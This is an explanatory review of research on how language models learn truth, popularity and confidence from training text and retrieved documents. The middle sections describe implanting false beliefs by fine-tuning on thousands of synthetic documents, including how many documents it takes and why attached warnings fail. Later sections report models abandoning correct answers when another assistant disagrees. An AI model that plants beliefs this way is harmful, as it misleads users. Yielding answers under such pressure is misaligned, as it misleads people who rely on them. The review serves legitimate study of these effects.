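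But the "certain-false" label marks events that didn't happen according to the text, rather than false claims. The labels come from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators judged from the text alone whether an event happened. In the sentence "the army failed to take the town", the taking of the town is certain-false, although the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that mentions of events that didn't happen cluster in articles, but not that errors do.

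In the artificial language, the "true" fact about a subject is the one that appears with it most often. A model that learned to separate true from false this way would classify a myth as true if it were popular enough.

### Types of author

In a related proposal, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn types of author. Truthful authors may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model may group these authors into a truthful *persona*. The model could then answer a question as that type of author would, even on subjects where most texts are wrong.

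Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant model, on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the others. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts.) The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. The training questions had no factual connection with the test questions, so the model can't have learned the test answers from them. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't help.

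But the model could have learned something more superficial, such as answering "no", which is often correct in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

An experiment with invented arithmetic shows more clearly when the persona mechanism could work. Each of four symbols had a true meaning and a false one, for example addition and subtraction, and each equation was labelled with its author's name. In the training texts, some authors used only three of the four symbols, and the model then had to predict how they would use the fourth. If the texts included other authors who were truthful about all four symbols, the model predicted that a truthful author would stay truthful. If every other author was right about some symbols and wrong about others, it predicted that even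 the most truthful author would get the fourth symbol wrong, because the most similar author had done so.

A truthful persona therefore depends on authors who are right across many subjects and recognizable as a group. Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features their models used, or whether those features have anything to do with truth. They also define truthful text as agreeing with what most experts in a field accept, which doesn't settle what counts as truthful when the experts are divided.

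### Learning from a source's record

A model might also learn to trust a source because its earlier statements proved useful. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this with made-up names for famous people. The model read definitions, such as "xyz means Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which worked like the name of a source. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

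The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new names, again with the two strings but without questions or answers. When they tested it on those names, it relied more on the definitions that carried the reliable string. Training had not directly rewarded this, since nothing in the second stage showed whether a definition was right.

The effect was small, and in Pythia, the model family the researchers mainly used, it became noticeable only at about a billion parameters. In one test, the model made even better use of definitions with a string it had never seen, a result the researchers couldn't explain. They used only artificial data.

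A source's good record could also override the evidence. In a variant where the reliable string was right 95% of the time, the model learned more from that string's occasional wrong definitions than from the unreliable source's correct ones, even though the questions and answers it had trained on contradicted the wrong definitions.

### Implanting a false belief

There is less evidence that the apparent source matters when the documents are more realistic. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used another model to write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and then fine-tuned a model on them. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. Rewriting the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none made no difference to how far the model accepted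 the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance somewhat on some tests.

The documents' consistency with one another and direct support for the claim mattered more. Revising vague, inconsistent documents for clarity and consistency improved the results substantially, while making them look more realistic did little. As in Krestnikov's experiment, consistency seems to help a falsehood, though here the researchers compared good and bad versions of the same false story.

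The models also used the false claims in other tasks. The one trained on the cake documents applied the false temperature when writing software for an oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. For most claims, the models still gave the false answer when told that their training had included something false and asked to reason from first principles. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, were less firmly established. A model might use that law to solve a physics problem and then identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

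Slocum and colleagues tested how many documents this takes by training models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The models usually came to accept a claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most. These numbers don't establish a threshold for ordinary training, because the researchers trained on one claim at a time, after pretraining, and mixed in only an equal number of ordinary web pages. In pretraining, a few thousand documents would be a tiny fraction of the data.

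Repetition could often replace new documents. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer distinct documents, each repeated more often, models accepted the more plausible claims at about the same rate. But acceptance of one far-fetched claim fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000. Forty thousand paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the questions were direct, but much less well when a task involved the claim only indirectly.

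### Warnings that training loses

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of each document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced acceptance only for the most implausible claims. Yet when the researchers asked a model directly whether such a document was trustworthy, it easily identified the notice and the falsehood.

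Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues examined this more thoroughly in 2026 and named the effect *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. Each training document presented a claim as fact, with several sentences before and after it warning that the claim was false and that nobody should believe it.

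The researchers measured belief by asking 50 questions about each claim and counting the answers that treated it as true. In Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model with publicly available weights, an average of 2.5% of answers did so before the training. The average rose to 88.6% after training on the documents with warnings, nearly as high as the 92.4% after training on the same documents without warnings. But when the original model was given the documents with warnings in its prompt, without training on them, the average was only 15.3%. So the model could understand the warnings, but training on them did not make it apply them later.

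Warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't prevent the effect. Adding the true story, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced belief to 39.9%. Putting the negation inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked. With documents written that way, belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for another, that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied the dentist claim when asked openly, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank.

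Statements of uncertainty also had little effect. The researchers labelled claims as fiction, or as having a 3% probability of being true, and trained a smaller Qwen model on the labelled documents. The model's average belief in the claims rose from 12% to above 97% with either label, whether the label appeared only at the beginning and end of a document or around every relevant sentence. If an author describes a theory at length and adds that it is probably wrong, a model could therefore learn the theory without the author's doubt, which would affect the confidence it states. However, the labels in these tests were outside the sentences that made the claims, so the results don't show what happens when the sentence itself includes a word like "perhaps".

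The researchers partly explained the effect with a two-stage experiment on the claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first trained a model on the marked documents together with 150 questions whose answers didn't support the claim. The model learned to deny the eruption, and it predicted the documents just as well as a model that accepted the claim. When they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, belief quickly returned. Predicting the documents therefore didn't require believing in the eruption, and the researchers don't yet know why training drifted towards belief anyway.

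### Does this happen in pretraining?

Some readers objected that fine-tuning on one invented story differs greatly from pretraining. If statements that something is untrue generally had no effect on models, they should describe Harry Potter as a real person, since vast amounts of text recount his adventures. In pretraining, other text about the same people and events can also counteract a false story, while these experiments train the model on the false story repeatedly.

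Mayne and colleagues replied that many documents describe Harry Potter as a character in books and films, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of a label. In an informal experiment, they mixed equal numbers of documents that asserted a claim and documents that put a denial in the same sentence as the claim. For the more far-fetched claims, belief ended up near zero. This result supports their reply, but it also gives the objectors reason to expect less trouble in pretraining wherever plenty of text plainly contradicts a false story.

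A model can sometimes recognize fiction without a label. After training on documents about a made-up earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023, Kimi K2.5 often recalled the event while reasoning and then dismissed it as the plot of a film. The researchers suggested that a model may need a fictional setting in which to place a false story, and that a warning alone doesn't provide one.

Another objection was that the researchers had trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. Changing the size of that set made little difference, but the researchers tested only small sizes. They agreed that training all the parameters and using lower learning rates were worth trying. They suspect that models have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn how to use them. A small attempt to teach models this gave mixed or negative results.

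Mayne and colleagues also looked for the effect in ordinary training data. Retracted scientific papers are a natural test case, but later discussion of the papers and copies without the retraction notice make the cause hard to isolate. Negation Neglect is therefore well established for this kind of fine-tuning, but its importance in pretraining is unknown. Mayne and colleagues do conclude that if models have a learned mechanism for trusting sources, it is weaker than one might expect or doesn't extend to explicit warnings.

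### When both sides are coherent

Rival views on a contested question are usually coherent systems rather than collections of random errors. On the Homeric question, for example, each side has a consistent account of what the two poems share and where they differ. Both views may therefore lack the advantage that correct answers had over random errors in Krestnikov's models. If those results carry over to large models, training would leave two equally common views about equally probable, and would otherwise favour the more common one. Casual references to Homer as the author of both poems could then lead a model to favour single authorship.

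Clues about sources would help less than usual, because scholars on both sides publish in the same journals, write in the same style and agree about most settled facts. A model that had learned to give more weight to classicists than to gossip pages would still have no basis for favouring one group of classicists over the other.

The evidence could still have an influence because a view has to fit with everything else a model has learned. Krestnikov's false rules had little to conflict with beyond the correct solutions, whereas a theory about Homer has consequences for the history of the Greek language and for archaeology. Slocum and colleagues found it harder to implant claims that contradicted basic knowledge, which suggests that such conflicts count against a claim. But the rival theories in a long-running dispute have usually been adapted to the accepted facts, so the remaining conflicts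 may be subtle. Slocum and colleagues' best predictor of successful implanting was the probability the model gave the false answer before the training. How hard a claim is to implant may therefore depend partly on how often the opposite appeared in the model's earlier training data.

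## Whether popular answers get higher confidence

If most of the training text supports one side of a question, that side usually becomes the model's most likely answer, but the model won't necessarily state high confidence in it. A model asked who directed a film could give a name because it is famous, and still give a confidence of only 40%.

### Counting names in the training text

Researchers can seldom count how often something appears in a model's training text, because most developers keep the text private. But the research institute Ai2 publishes the text for its OLMo models. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted names in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two of these models. They chose 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products, half mentioned very often and half very rarely.

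They then asked the models either to score each one's popularity from 0 to 1,000 or to choose the more popular of two, and calculated a ranking from the choices. The table gives the average rank correlation of each measure with the counts in the training text, where 1 would mean the same order.

| Measure | 7-billion model | 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.755 |
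| Model's scores | 0.614 | 0.753 |
| Model's choices between pairs | 0.737 | 0.795 |

Among the rarely mentioned names, page views barely correlated with the counts (0.10), while the larger model's choices still correlated weakly (0.31). Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia. The correlations are consistent with that but don't test it directly, because each is between one measure and the counts, and none is between the models' judgments and the page views. Choosing only very common and very rare names also raises the overall correlations, since even a rough measure of fame separates the two groups.

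Mozafari and colleagues study entities and leave claims to future work. A model asked how popular something is should rely on how often people mention it. But it would be wrong for the model to treat an answer as true because it is popular.

When a model hasn't learned which of two countries is larger, picking the one named more often in its training text will often give the right answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62, on logarithmic scales, between a country's area and how often its name appears in OLMo 2's training text.

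### One fact in two orders

Comparing statements that have exactly the same evidence helps separate the effect of frequency from the effect of evidence. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with relations that hold in both directions. For example, if the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl, then Raúl has a sibling named Diego. The researchers asked OLMo 2 models about thousands of such pairs in both orders and counted how often each name appears in Dolma, Ai2's published collection of training text.

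When one spouse's name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other's fewer than 1,000 times, the 32-billion-parameter model accepted 70.9% of the marriages with the more common name first and 45.0% with it second. For siblings, the figures were 78.6% and 67.5%. The gap narrowed as the rarer name became more common, and it was not significant when both names were common. For places that border each other, the order of the names made little difference at any frequency.

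The order of the names in a sentence doesn't affect the evidence that two people are married. He and colleagues suggest that famous names usually come first in ordinary text, so the model has seen that order more often. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025) describes the result as a drop in the model's confidence. But the researchers counted yes-or-no answers, and a "no" could reflect a probability of 49% or 1%. All the statements were true, so a general tendency to accept sentences that open with a famous name would produce the same gap. The name counts are also approximate, because He and colleagues searched for the names as strings of text, so two people with the same name would share a count.

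### Confidence in wrong answers

Models answer questions about common subjects more accurately, so a model could be more confident in popular answers only because they are more often right. Looking only at wrong answers rules out this explanation. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models, including an early version of ChatGPT, who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer. They measured popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover the answer and, separately, by how many Wikipedia articles mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

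For films and songs, all six models assigned higher probability to wrong answers that appeared with the subject more often. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after the researchers controlled for the popularity of the subject and of the answer. There was no such relation for basketball players, perhaps because players and their birthplaces rarely appear together. Results for the answer's popularity alone were mixed. On films, the five open models were more confident in popular wrong answers, but ChatGPT was slightly less confident in them.

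So the better-supported pattern is that models are overconfident in names closely associated with the subject, such as a film's producer given as its director. But a close association is also some evidence that an answer is correct. ChatGPT's correct answers about films appeared with the film in a median of 9 articles, compared with 2 for its wrong answers. When Ni and colleagues gave a small program this count as well as the model's probability, its chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one rose from 84.0% to 87.7%.

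Ni and colleagues also say that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, or more closely associated with the subject. In ChatGPT's basketball answers, the wrong city was more popular, with pages in a median of 186 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 75 for the right one. For films, the wrong answer was less popular, with a median of 5 compared with 21. The study is correlational, and it uses Wikipedia as a proxy for training data that the researchers couldn't see.

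Results from a more recent model suggest that popularity affects how much a model remembers more than how often it is right. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the reference facts about the least popular entities and 39% of those about the most popular, while the share of its statements that were correct rose only from 76% to 79%.

### Making the wrong options famous

Correlations can't show what would happen to the same question if the wrong answers were better known. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, built a benchmark called PopMCQ to find out. They took 12,210 questions from four existing collections, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, and scored every answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. From these they made six multiple-choice versions of each question, with four options apiece:

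| Version | Options |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The right answer and three random wrong ones |
| Popular trap | The right answer and the three most popular wrong ones, all more popular than it |
| Gradient | The right answer and wrong ones at three levels of popularity, all above it |
| Direct contest | The right answer, the most popular wrong one and two of medium popularity |
| Reverse | The right answer and three less popular wrong ones |
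| None of the above | "None of the above" is right; one very popular wrong answer and two obscure ones |

Where a question had too few suitable wrong answers for the gradient, contest or reverse version, the researchers used the baseline options instead.

The study tested 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. When the models' choices were grouped by popularity, average confidence was between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. These figures come from the popular trap, where every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so they do not by themselves show severe overconfidence in popular answers.

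Suppose the options in a trap question have popularity scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The last must be the right one, so any choice scoring above 0.7 is wrong, even if the model guessed at random. The low accuracy in the top band therefore does little to show whether popularity attracted the models.

The same problem affects the correlation between choosing a popular option and being right, which averaged −0.86 in the trap version of MuSiQue, one of the four collections. Random guessing would give −0.77 if the options had the same four popularity scores in every question. Abdallah and colleagues also took questions that a model had answered correctly without seeing any options, and found that 99.8% of its errors on the trap version went to a more popular option than the right one. But the wrong options in the trap version are the more popular ones, so errors would go to them even if the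 model ignored popularity. They also report that models got the reverse version right for 29% of the questions they missed in the trap, and take this as proof that the models knew the answers, although guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

Accuracy is a fairer test, because the design doesn't determine it. Averaged over all the open models and collections, accuracy was 42.5% in the baseline, 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% in the reverse version. On MuSiQue, it rose between the baseline and the trap from 44.9% to 45.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 29.3% to 33.6% for Gemma 2 9B. Abdallah and colleagues explain that a world-famous name unrelated to the question can be easier to rule out than an obscure but plausible one. That is reasonable, but the results show little sign that famous wrong answers made these models less accurate.

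The cleaner evidence comes from stronger models, though these have since been replaced by newer ones. On the 874 MuSiQue questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% in the baseline to 58.7% in the trap, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, from 70.1% to 64.5%. Claude and Gemini did slightly better in the reverse version than in the baseline, as expected if popular wrong answers mislead them. GPT-4o rated the popular options as slightly more plausible, which could account for part of the fall.

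These results need checking because two figures in the same table are inconsistent. One is accuracy, and the other is the share of choices that fell on one of the two most popular options. In the trap, the right answer is never one of those two, so the figures can't add up to more than 100%. For Claude they add up to 109.2% (50.5% and 58.7%), and the totals for Gemini and o1-mini are also above 100%. Either the researchers calculated the share differently from how they describe it, or some of the numbers are wrong.

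"Confidence" in PopMCQ means the probability a model gives to the letter of its chosen option, not the confidence it states. This probability didn't rise much with the option's popularity. In the baseline version of MuSiQue, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to 0.10 across the 22 open models. In the trap version, it was negative for 20 of them, possibly because the models gave slightly higher probabilities to their correct answers, which were always the least popular options.

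### Dividing popularity out

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction. They treat a model's probability for an option as the product of two factors, one that depends only on the option's popularity (a *prior*) and one for everything else the model has learned:

observed probability ∝ popularity prior × remaining belief

Dividing the observed probability by the prior should then recover the remaining belief. In practice, they multiply each probability by a weight that falls as popularity rises, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The weight is

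weight = 1 − b × (option's popularity / highest popularity in the question)

where b is the estimated strength of the bias. They give this example, with b = 0.732:

| Option | Popularity | Model's probability | Weight | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40% | 0.27 | 22% |
| B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.52 | 27% |
| C (correct) | 0.35 | 20% | 0.72 | 30% |
| D | 0.40 | 15% | 0.68 | 21% |

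Option A's 0.40 falls to 0.107, while C's 0.20 falls only to 0.144, so C now ranks first. The last step moves all four probabilities towards 25%, leaving C at 28%.

The correction raised average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. But the right answer there is always the least popular option, so a program that always chose that option would score 100%. The gain in the baseline was much smaller, from 42.5% to 49.6%, and right answers tend to be obscure in that version too. In the largest of the four collections, more than half of the right answers had a popularity score below 0.1. The researchers also estimated b from a sample of questions with known answers, and contested questions don't have known answers.

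A more basic problem with this correction is that popularity is sometimes evidence. In the country comparison, dividing out how often people mention each country would discard a useful clue. The correction makes sense only if the popularity it removes is unrelated to the truth, and people who disagree about a claim usually also disagree about whether its popularity is evidence for it.

### Confidence learned from talk about confidence

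None of these experiments traced the confidence a model states when asked how sure it is to its training data. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to do this in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, with a method called TracVC. They had a model answer a question and then give the probability that its answer was correct. They searched the training data for ten texts that shared words with the question and answer, such as texts about the film or person in question. They also searched for ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply, such as texts that used the word "confidence" in an unrelated setting.

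To compare their influence, the researchers used *gradients*. A gradient describes how training on a text would adjust the model's internal numbers to make that text more probable. If a training text and the model's exchange with the user call for similar adjustments, learning the first should have made the second more likely. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

influence = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

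Here g₁ is the gradient for the training text, and g₂ is the gradient for the whole exchange. The influence is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

For each question, Xia and colleagues compared the influence of every text about the question's content with that of every text about confidence, making 100 comparisons. They then divided the number of comparisons in which the content text had more influence by the number in which the confidence text did. Over all five question sets, this ratio was 1.42 for OLMo 2 7B (content texts had more influence in about 59% of comparisons), 1.16 for the older OLMo 7B (54%) and 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B (44%). In the largest model, texts merely about confidence tended to have more influence than texts about the content.

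This fits a third explanation of stated confidence, besides popularity and evidence, in which the model repeats a habit learned from its training examples. If the "80%" about Homer came from such a habit, neither deleting thousands of casual references to "Homer's *Odyssey*" nor adding a strong new study of the poem's language would change it. Finding that confidence doesn't follow popularity therefore wouldn't show that it follows evidence. TracVC can't separate popularity from evidence either, since it would count both a passing mention of Homer and a careful study of the poems as content.

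The method is also rough. It finds texts by shared words, so it can miss relevant texts that are worded differently, and the researchers didn't check its estimates by retraining a model without the texts it found. Removing the stated number from the exchange hardly changed the ratios. Xia and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means the ratios do little to explain why a model gave one number and not another.

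### What post-training and reasoning change

Post-training can sharply raise a model's stated confidence without making it more accurate. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three pretrained models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4% after this training, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

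On that test the higher confidence was an improvement, because the pretrained model had been far too unsure. But the post-trained model's confidence was nearly the same on every test:

| Question set | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| School science | 82.2% | 90.4% |
| Common sense | 75.9% | 91.1% |
| Academic and professional subjects | 68.4% | 91.8% |

The model's confidence was highest where its accuracy was lowest. A general tendency to express high confidence would produce this pattern. If the model had tracked either the evidence or its own familiarity with each subject, its confidence should have varied more. Stated confidence did vary in Qwen2.5 7B, one of the other two models, ranging from 39% to 69% after post-training. It was lowest on the common-sense questions, which Qwen2.5 7B answered most accurately.

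One cause may be the rewards used in post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research showing that the programs that score a model's answers often give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct. Stated confidence can then diverge from the model's internal probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than those probabilities on the same hard ten-option questions. PopMCQ's option probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to the confidence the models would state.

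Post-training doesn't seem to erase what a model learned about its own uncertainty in pretraining. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity linked to confidence in pretrained models and used it to raise or lower the confidence that the post-trained versions stated. Xia and colleagues found that post-training had no consistent effect on the sources of confidence. Some later stages of post-training raised the content ratio for OLMo 7B and a Llama model but not for the two OLMo 2 models, and post-training seldom moved a ratio from one side of 1 to the other.

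Reasoning before answering generally helps calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models' stated confidence became better calibrated as their reasoning went on. Ordinary models also improved after seeing three examples of slow, careful reasoning. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reasoning models often remain overconfident when they are wrong.

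Reasoning models may be better calibrated because they weigh evidence or because of how their reasoning is worded. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that preventing a model from writing certain short phrases changed its confidence. A model might write a phrase such as "wait, let me check" whether or not it actually checks anything. It is also unclear whether reasoning reduces the effect of popularity. In PopMCQ, o1-mini lost slightly less accuracy in the trap than Claude or Gemini, but telling open models to think step by step improved their accuracy there by at most about four points. To learn whether reasoning weakens the link between frequency and stated confidence, researchers would need to measure both, with and without reasoning, in a model whose training text they can search.

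## How models weigh repetition and evidence in documents they read

Many assistants now search the web before they answer. A view's popularity can then influence the answer twice, through the training text and through the pages the search returns.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks whether one poet composed both the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*. The assistant writes one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Software cuts the pages into passages, picks those that best match the question, and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then predicts an answer from the question and the passages. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*.

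A view that many sites repeat has an advantage before the model reads anything, because more of the pages the search software can choose from support it. If the software keeps ten passages, eight might come from study guides that credit Homer with both the Iliad and the Odyssey, and only one from a scholar who argues for two poets. Repetition alone may then lead the model to favour the one-poet view even more when it reads the passages in its prompt.

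Developers can try to correct this before the model sees the passages. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) built a fact-checking system that searches for both a claim and its negation, ranks the sentences it finds and removes duplicates. With evidence from Google, adding the search for the negation raised accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and claim set, usually by less than three percentage points. But the system recognizes duplicates by their wording, so two paraphrases of one press release would both remain.

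### What makes a passage convincing

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models respond to passages placed in the prompt. To build their ConflictingQA dataset, they had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. They kept a page only if two other models agreed on which side it took. From each page they used the passage of up to 512 tokens that best matched the question.

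The researchers then showed a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage, told it to use only those, and recorded its answer. A passage's *win rate* is how often the model sides with it:

win rate = comparisons in which the model gives the passage's answer / all comparisons with opposing passages

For example, a "yes" passage might be paired with each of six "no" passages, in both orders. If the model answers "yes" in 9 of the 12 comparisons, the "yes" passage's win rate is 75%.

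The five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat, responded mostly to how relevant a passage looked. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised a passage's win rate substantially. Features that people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect or a slightly negative one. The models' own ratings of how convincing a passage was were only weakly related to its win rate.

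Ignoring references can be reasonable, since the models couldn't look them up. Their response to the added line is harder to defend, because announcing a topic provides no evidence about it. The researchers left out each page's address and date, so the models couldn't consider the publisher's reputation. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of repetition because it used only one passage on each side.

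Newer models still tend not to mention disagreement among the documents they read. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B 100 ConflictingQA questions with their conflicting passages. They split each answer into separate claims and checked every claim against every passage. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were supported by some passages and contradicted by others. These figures would usually exclude a claim that acknowledged both sides, because a passage that supported part of a claim was treated as supporting the claim. Prompting the models for balance changed the figures by two points or less.

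### Invented sources and repeated tables

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on who made a statement and how often it appears. They used 13 open models from 2024 and 2025, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, place or organization, identical except for one detail, such as a nationality. They made 7,440 pairs of tables and also invented the sources, so a model could not have learned either the answer or a source's reputation in training.

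They measured how far naming the sources changed the probability of the answer in table A:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources)

If a model gave A 50% without sources and 65% when A came from a government agency and B from a social media account, its preference for the agency would be 15 percentage points.

All the models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. All 13 also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. So a source's popularity can make a model favour it even when its statement appears only once in the prompt.

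The researchers next gave the models the government agency's version and a conflicting version from social media accounts, which they presented in three ways. The table shows how much each presentation changed the models' preference on average, compared with a single account contradicting the agency.

| Social media side | Average change | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
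| One table credited to both accounts | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |

A second account might add evidence if it is independent of the first, but printing the first account's table twice adds none. A reader who weighed the sources would therefore have treated the first two cases alike and ignored the repetition in the third. The models instead responded strongly to repeated text and only slightly to a second source. They also preferred repeated tables with no source to single tables with a named one.

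Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept an unchanged copy of Gemma 3 4B, the *teacher*, and trained another copy, the *student*, to minimize

loss = 0.2 × KL(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 × KL(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition)

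KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the pretraining loss. The larger term penalizes the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice, and the smaller one preserves its other preferences. The tables were attributed to newspapers and private individuals in training, and to government agencies and social media in the test. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 when a repeated table with no source competed with one from a government agency. The student kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the competing table came from social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

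Exact copies are the easiest case, since software could delete them, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the training would work on realistic documents. A model that discounts repeated text also may not recognize which sources are independent. The models had to choose without reasoning first. When the researchers allowed the reply "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, though Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% of the probability when no sources were named.

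### When another assistant disagrees

A document can also contain someone's verdict without any evidence, and *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested how models respond to one. The models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. They then read that another AI assistant had given the opposite answer, with no reasons, and had to reconsider. In one version of the prompt this assistant was anonymous, and in the other it was called "specialized" in the field, so the "expert" was an AI system rather than a human.

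The last four models in the table answered only 250 questions, with different prompts.

| Model | Correct answers dropped, anonymous | Correct answers dropped, specialist | Wrong answers changed, specialist | Accuracy change, specialist (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% | 23.3% | 26.1% | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6% | 10.2% | 22.6% | −6.8 |
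| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 15.5% | 62.0% | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.0% | 11.4% | 65.6% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 5.8% | 12.6% | 22.2% | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.0% | 4.4% | 13.0% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 14.8% | +0.4 |

All nine models changed wrong answers more readily than correct ones when the specialist disagreed, yet eight lost accuracy, because they had far more correct answers to lose. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. If it drops 5% of its correct answers, it loses 45, and it has to fix 45 of its 100 errors to make up for them. In general, if a is the initial accuracy, revision helps only when

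(share of wrong answers changed) / (share of correct answers dropped) > a / (1 − a)

At 90% accuracy the ratio has to exceed nine. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 11 and was the only model above its threshold.

The reported accuracies and reversal rates imply that the first five models together dropped about 18% of their correct answers in medicine, 16% in law and 7% in science. The newer four dropped about 5% in medicine, 8% in law and 7% in science.

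Much of the newer models' apparent advantage in holding on to correct answers in those figures may come from the change of test. GPT-4o-mini reversed 18.4% of all its answers in the main experiment, but only 7.4% in a smaller one with prompts like those the newer models received. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, did worse in the smaller experiment, reversing 13.6%. Gemini 3.6 Flash reversed about 5%, close to the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best evidence of improvement is that Claude Opus 4.8 reversed 2.8%, compared with 7.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.

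Adding a short argument made the models more likely to abandon their answers. When a specialist disagreed and gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini dropped 27.7% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell by almost 20 points. The anonymous and specialist assistants gave identical arguments, so any difference came from the label. The specialist label raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three older models and by an average of 2 points in four newer models.

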